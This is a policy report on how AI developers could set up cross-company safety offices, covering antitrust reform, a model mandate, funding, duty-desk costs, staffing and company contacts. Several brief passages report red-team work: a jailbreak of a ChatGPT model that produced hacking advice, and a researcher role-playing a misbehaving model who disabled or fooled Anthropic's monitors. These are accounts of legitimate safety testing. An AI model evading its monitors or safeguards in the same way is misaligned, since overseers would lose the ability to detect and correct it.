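Among other reforms, Felstead proposes that Congress amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The act guarantees rule-of-reason treatment for many joint research projects and limits damages to actual losses if the partners notify the government. It probably covers shared safety tests already, but it excludes output restrictions, so he suggests an exception for pauses that are short, transparent and tied to a specific danger.

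Congress could also exempt the sharing of information about frontier risks, as it did for cyber threats in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Law Reform Institute has drafted such a bill. The exemption would suit a cross-company office well if it were permanent. Congress let the cyber law lapse for about six weeks in late 2025, and an office can't stop sending warnings whenever its exemption expires.

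Guidance would be quicker than legislation, although a binding pause needs a law. The justice department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and Felstead wants new ones with a safe harbour for AI safety. Meanwhile, companies can describe a planned exchange to the justice department and ask whether it would object. A favourable letter wouldn't stop a private lawsuit, but it should reassure companies enough to share routine warnings about faults.

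### A model mandate

The mandate below combines the cases and arguments above. No developer has adopted it, and its time limits are judgments rather than findings. The mandate is for an office inside a frontier developer, where the board can grant every power without new legislation. An industry body would need the same terms, except any power over releases, in its members' contracts. A government office would need the terms in a statute.

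1. Purpose. The office finds faults and incidents that may affect more than one developer, warns those at risk and coordinates the company's response with theirs.
2. Authority. The board grants this mandate. Only the board may change it, close the office or dismiss its head.
3. Information. The office may see test results, incident records and monitoring alerts for all models, including unreleased ones. It may speak to any employee in private. It has no access to customer data or legal advice unless the board agrees.
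4. Answers. A named executive answers urgent questions within 24 hours and others within ten working days. Unanswered questions go to the board.
5. Releases. The office may delay a release once, for up to 72 hours, to check a serious finding. Only the chief executive or the board may extend the delay, and the board receives the office's advice in either case.
6. Warnings. The office may warn another developer or a victim without the chief executive's approval. Lawyers have two hours to object, and the board's duty member settles any dispute the same day.
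7. Competition. A warning contains the fault, the evidence and any known fix. The office never discusses prices, customers or release dates with competitors, and never asks them to promise a pause.
8. Reporters. Employees and embedded assessors may report to the office in confidence. The company may not punish an honest report, and the board hears complaints of retaliation.
9. Publication. Every six months the office publishes the number of warnings it sent and received, the typical delay and the number of times someone overrode it. It describes each serious fault after a fix or after 90 days, whichever comes first, and leaves out details that would help an attacker.
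10. Overrides. Anyone who overrides the office gives written reasons to the board within a day.
11. Review. Internal audit checks the office every year and after any serious incident.

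## Money, staff and skills

The mandate would let an office warn another developer within hours, on any day of the week. To do so, the office has to pay someone to be on duty, and the other developer needs someone to answer the phone. Some bodies that now work across companies would struggle to pay for a permanent duty desk.

### What existing bodies spend

| Body | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025 | At least two by June 2024 |
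| CAISSI | $10 million a year from Congress in 2024, 2025 and 2026; about $15 million in 2026 with a loan | Under a third of the UK institute's in mid-2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million in 2025–26; £60 million a year planned until 2029–30; another £120 million announced in October 2026 | More than 100 technical staff in 2026 |
| METR | Income of $13.6 million and spending of $8.2 million in 2024 | 25 technical and 7 operations staff in 2026, plus leaders and policy staff |

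The Frontier Model Forum's revenue figures come from its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*. Its first tax filing, which Siviq reproduces, covers July 2023 to June 2024. Almost all of the $2 million it received that year came from membership dues. The Forum had four founding members, so they probably paid about $500,000 each. Six members at that rate would produce the $3 million it received the next year. It spent only $1.03 million in that first year, about a fifth of it on legal fees.

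CAISI's regular budget has stayed at $10 million for three years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The centre also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology, so the think tank IFP puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million. The loan helps to explain why published comparisons with the British institute disagree. Transformer, which counts the loan, puts the British institute's funding at almost six times the American centre's, while the Associated Press, which leaves it out, puts it at about eight times.

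People often misquote the British institute's budget. DSIT (2025), the ministry that runs the institute, allocated it £66 million for the year to March 2026. To maintain current operations, DSIT planned £60 million a year for the following four years (£240 million in total). In September 2026, a column in Mint still gave the annual budget as about £66 million. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million but gave no timetable. Spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the new money would raise the budget to £100 million a year.

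METR's figures are the oldest. They come from its 2024 tax filing, published in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, and METR has hired more people since.

Comparing these bodies by size can mislead, because the table mixes income with budgets and the four financial years start in different months. The bodies also do different work. The Forum doesn't need a large testing laboratory, and it relies on experts whose salaries its members pay. Staff counts are also hard to compare. DSIT counts more than 100 technical staff at the British institute, while The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives roughly 100 employees in all. The British institute clearly has the most money, but the ratios are a poor guide to how much cross-company work each body could do.

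### Where the money comes from

Member fees are the quickest funding to arrange, since companies can agree on them without a legislature, but they are easy to withdraw. If the Forum's members pay equal fees, each supplies about 17% of its revenue, and two departures would reduce that revenue by a third. Each voting member also appoints a director, so the people who approve the budget work for companies that the Forum might need to criticise.

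A compulsory levy stops a company from resigning to save money, but it doesn't guarantee the office's independence. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a US regulator of savings banks, relied on fees from the banks it supervised, and Washington Mutual supplied between 12% and 15% of its revenue. A Senate subcommittee reported in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) that examiners had found more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank over five years. The agency didn't force the bank to fix them, and the bank failed in 2008. Lenders could also switch regulators by changing their charter, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did when it moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. The Forum probably gets a larger share of its revenue from each member than the Office of Thrift Supervision got from Washington Mutual.

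Levies work better when the companies paying them can't choose their regulator or set its budget. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its costs from the companies it licenses, but Congress decides each year how much it may spend, so a utility that resents an inspection can't cut the Commission's budget. Among the new AI laws, New York's charge on large developers comes closest to this arrangement.

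Government appropriations make an office depend on politicians instead of developers. CAISSI's budget has been steadier than its leadership, but raising the budget is slow. The AI Security and Innovation Act would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. FedScoop reports that he withdrew an amendment for the larger sum because nobody yet knew what the centre would need. Transformer blames a House rule that limits such bills to a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. If the bill passes, Congress must still appropriate the money separately. The British plan covers four years, which makes it easier to offer lasting jobs, but DSIT calls the plan's figures a guide and can move money between programmes.

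Donations made up 99.7% of METR's income in 2024. METR accepts no money from AI companies and bars donations from employees of frontier developers. It ended 2024 with $5.4 million in net assets, enough for about eight months at that year's rate of spending.

Philanthropy often arrives in large, irregular amounts from a few donors. The research group Epoch AI received $8.5 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. An office would struggle to plan a permanent rota around such grants without a large reserve.

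Some donors also have ties to the industry. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, is a backer of the AI Safety Fund. The Forum's founding companies and several philanthropists set up this $12 million research fund in 2023. An outside institute managed it at first, but the Forum took over when the institute announced in 2025 that it was closing. An industry body therefore now manages money intended partly for independent evaluations.

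A new body between companies could ask members to commit fees for three years and forfeit them if they leave. It would also need a reserve of about a year's costs. A legislature could later replace the fees with a levy, but the body could open without one.

### The cost of a duty desk

Staffing one seat around the clock takes about 5.25 people, because a week has 168 hours and someone on a 40-hour contract might be available for an average of 32 of them after leave, illness, training and handovers. Two seats would let one person call the affected companies while the other checks the finding, but would take about 10.5 people. At $300,000 a year each, those staff would cost $3.15 million a year, more than the Forum's total revenue in its 2025 financial year.

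The $300,000 is an assumption. METR's advertisement for a *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* in Berkeley offers $286,000 to $503,000, so it is low for such specialists in California. It is high for the British institute, where staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000), according to The New York Times.

| Arrangement | People | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
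| One seat, day and night | 5.25 | $1.58 million |
| Two seats, day and night | 10.5 | $3.15 million |
| Two seats, only 28 usable hours a person | 12 | $3.6 million |
| Two seats, 36 usable hours a person | 9.3 | $2.8 million |
| Two seats at the UK institute's top pay, without pension or payroll tax | 10.5 | $2.05 million |
| Two seats at the middle of METR's advertised range | 10.5 | $4.1 million |
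| Two seats in office hours, then one person on call | 6 | $1.97 million |

The table leaves out managers, lawyers, software and secure rooms. Salaries and benefits were about 39% of the Forum's spending in its first year, and salaries were about half of METR's in 2024. Even allowing for the unusually high fixed costs of new organisations, a desk with a $3.15 million payroll could easily need a total budget of $5 million.

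On-call cover is cheaper because the same people can do other work. In the last row, six people cost $1.8 million. They take turns carrying the duty phone for the 128 hours a week outside office hours, and an allowance of $25 an hour adds about $166,000 a year. Filling two seats in office hours takes only 2.5 of the six, which leaves 3.5 to test models or rehearse with developers.

An on-call officer who has to wake up and log in might lose half an hour. That would have made little difference to Hugging Face, which waited ten days to learn whose models had attacked it. An on-call rota also suits the number of calls the office is likely to get at first. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Spread over a year, that would be about two notices a week,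 too few to keep a night shift busy. But incidents can come in clusters, and an office serving several developers would receive more calls. The office could add night shifts once on-call staff regularly lose sleep.

Frontier developers could easily afford even the full desk. Split among six members, its $3.15 million cost comes to $525,000 each, slightly more than the most METR offers one person. That would double what each member probably pays the Forum.

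The British government's October 2026 Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). At the exchange rate used above, that would fund the two-seat desk for about 17 years, so ministers presumably want many more investigators. The unit could also take charge during an incident.

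### Computing power and model access

The amount of computing power used to test a model affects the result. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute warned that cheaper tests may understate how dangerous a model is in a cyberattack, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A model with more time and attempts may get further into a network. An office that runs out of computing power halfway through a test could wrongly tell other developers that a fault is harmless.

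Developers often let testers use their models for free, so this resource doesn't appear in the testers' accounts. METR uses a significant amount of free tokens, the units in which developers measure model use. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in model credits to a separate British biosecurity laboratory. That is more than three years of the AI Security Institute's planned budget before the October increase.

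Free credits make sense, because few testers could pay full price for the volume they need. But a tester that relies on them has a reason to stay on good terms with the company it is testing. A contract could protect against this by fixing the quantity of credits a year ahead and stopping the company from reducing it after a bad result. Another protection is separate money for computing, such as the $600,000 that Coefficient Giving granted Epoch AI in July 2026.

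Access to unreleased models is scarcer than money or staff, and a government can interfere with it. In spring 2026 the British institute was the only non-American government body that could test Anthropic's Mythos, and it published findings six days after the company announced the model. In September, President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until American ones had finished. By 12 October the institute was testing frontier models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The institute had plenty of money and staff throughout, but it needed its ministers to negotiate with the White House.

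A safety office inside a developer has to compete with product teams for computing power. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to work on controlling AI much more intelligent than people. Its new Superalignment team was to lead the work. Because the 20% was of a fixed base, the promised amount would be only 2% of the total if OpenAI's capacity later grew tenfold.

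OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. Soon afterwards, *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to the 20% of computing power it was promised and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for more. Jan Leike said as he left that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. In August, Sam Altman described the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company, which is easier to meet because many more projects can count towards it.

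OpenAI has not published an account that would let outsiders check either version. The original four-year period runs until July 2027, and the embedded assessments don't cover the promise. A more useful pledge would guarantee a named office a fixed number of processor-hours each quarter and require the company to tell the board whenever someone refuses a request. A percentage is harder to check because the company can change what it counts as safety work.

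### The skills an office needs

Seven kinds of skill come up in cross-company work, but an office doesn't need a full-time person for each.

| Skill | Work on a warning | Where to find the person |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Reproduces the fault and tests whether other models share it | Permanent staff |
| Incident handling | Decides how urgent it is, assigns jobs and chases replies | Permanent staff on the duty rota |
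| Security | Reads logs, traces what an agent did and protects the report from theft | Permanent staff |
| Biology | Judges whether dangerous instructions would work | Cleared specialists on call |
| Competition law | Approves standard messages in advance and removes commercial details | Outside firm or the host's legal department |
| Negotiation | Agrees on contacts and confidentiality before an incident | Policy staff |
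| Records | Logs each call, decision and delay | One permanent person; the duty officer at night |

The British institute's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, already does several of these jobs. It recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and obtained hacking advice. The team gives such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the fault and reports back. A cross-company office would also try the same attack on rivals' models and call those companies if it worked.

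Biology is harder to cover. The AI Safety Fund supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research. An office without a virologist can use it to score a model. But someone still has to judge whether an unfamiliar recipe from a model would work, and a wrong guess could lead to a needless alarm or a missed danger.

Recent job advertisements from Britain's AI Security Institute emphasise testing and security more than calling other companies. In August 2026 the institute was seeking a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. Its *Expression of Interest* was for technical staff to work on "agentic controls and forensics". Forensics presumably includes working out after an incident what an agent did, so the institute seems to be adding operational skills to its testing work.

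The EU AI Office first recruited in 2024, when it called for technology specialists and administrative assistants. OpenAI advertised in December 2025 for a head of preparedness to run its dangerous-capability tests, threat models and safeguards as one programme. It offered $555,000 a year plus shares.

Computer incident response teams have more experience defining jobs that involve several organisations. FIRST, their international association, publishes a framework that lists coordination as a separate service and divides it into notifying people, passing on relevant information and tracking who is doing what. NIST's NICE framework breaks jobs such as incident response into tasks, knowledge and skills, which an AI office could adapt for job advertisements.

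Don Stikvoort's Security Incident Management Maturity Model (SIM3) assesses whether a team's arrangements would hold up under pressure. It grades an organisation's structure, people, tools and processes from 0 to 4. An office where everyone knows whom to call at Google but nobody has written it down would earn a 1. A written procedure earns a 2, formal approval by the head of the team a 3, and regular checks by someone above the team a 4. Under SIM3, a team should also have at least three members, so that it can keep working if one falls ill or resigns.

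These frameworks are mostly designed for cases in which somebody has attacked or misused a computer system. An AI office would have to add its own tests, such as whether two evaluators who read the same agent's logs agree on whether it was deceiving its users. Without such tests, the office could pass on poor judgments even if its procedures were excellent.

### Pay and borrowed staff

Most of the people who can judge a frontier model are people developers want to hire. Many of the British institute's staff turned down pay packages worth millions to work there. METR recently advertised pay starting at $286,000, more than anyone listed in its 2024 tax filing received, even including pay from a related organisation. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explains that the companies' safety arguments have become more complex, so METR needs staff who might otherwise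 work at those companies. Donors have to pay for METR's rising salaries.

An office doesn't need to match developers' pay for every post. It could pay a few evaluators a specialist rate and hire records and duty staff from hospitals or security teams at ordinary salaries. A good duty officer may resent earning half as much as an evaluator, but paying everyone $500,000 would make a round-the-clock desk too expensive for most budgets.

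Some institute staff describe their time there as a "tour of duty", and Michael Kratsios used the same phrase when he told Congress that CAISI needed money to recruit. A stay of about two years brings in recent knowledge of how developers work, which goes out of date quickly. But the office also loses contacts at other companies whenever someone leaves. It can reduce this loss by having each new person share an outgoing colleague's contacts for a month or two. Staff who expect to return to a developer may also not want to embarrass it, which is harder to avoid.

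On a secondment, an employer lends someone to another organisation, often while still paying them. A developer could lend an engineer with skills that a public salary wouldn't attract, but she would be checking her employer's rivals while it still decided her next promotion. To limit this conflict of interest, an office could have her build shared testing tools and keep her away from findings about any particular developer. American agencies have fewer options, because the federal exchange programme covers universities, state governments and many non-profits, but not ordinary companies. CAISI could borrow someone from a qualifying non-profit, but would have to hire an OpenAI engineer as a regular employee.

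Lending the office's staff to companies is also useful. For METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, playing a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, although monitors that could read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. An office would learn much less from reading a description of the monitors.

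Conflict-of-interest rules can be very expensive for the people they cover. Ian Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining the British institute. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 its value was expected to reach $900 billion. Developers pay staff partly in shares, so a rule that requires a sale will put off some good candidates.

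It is reasonable to require evaluators and duty officers to sell their shares in AI developers, and the office could allow them several months to do it. US law already bars federal officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, unless they get a waiver or an exemption applies. A gentler rule would let staff keep their shares and stay out of decisions about that company, but a finding about one developer can raise the value of its competitors, so someone with Anthropic shares couldn't be neutral about a serious fault in an OpenAI model either. Support staff who never see findings about particular models don't need to sell.

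### A named contact at each company

Even a well-staffed office needs each company to supply a contact who can act on a warning. Six developers would need 15 links to reach one another directly, but only six through a central office. For ten developers, the number falls from 45 to ten.

*Expectations for Computer Security Incident Response*, a 1998 internet standards document, asks each computer security team to publish its telephone number, time zone, working hours and encryption keys. An AI developer could give the office the same details for its own contact, name a deputy for every shift, and provide a second way to reach both people if an attacker has got into the company's email.

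The International Health Regulations require each country to designate a national focal point that the World Health Organization can reach at all times. But a committee that reviewed the regulations during the COVID-19 pandemic reported in 2021 that many focal points lacked the authority or resources to do their job.

A developer's security duty officer would need authority to wake an engineer, restrict a model for a few hours and reply to the office without waiting for the public affairs team. Policy staff can step in if the officer doesn't answer. To check that the arrangement works, the office could call each company once a quarter at an unannounced hour and publish how many calls reached someone with authority within 30 minutes.
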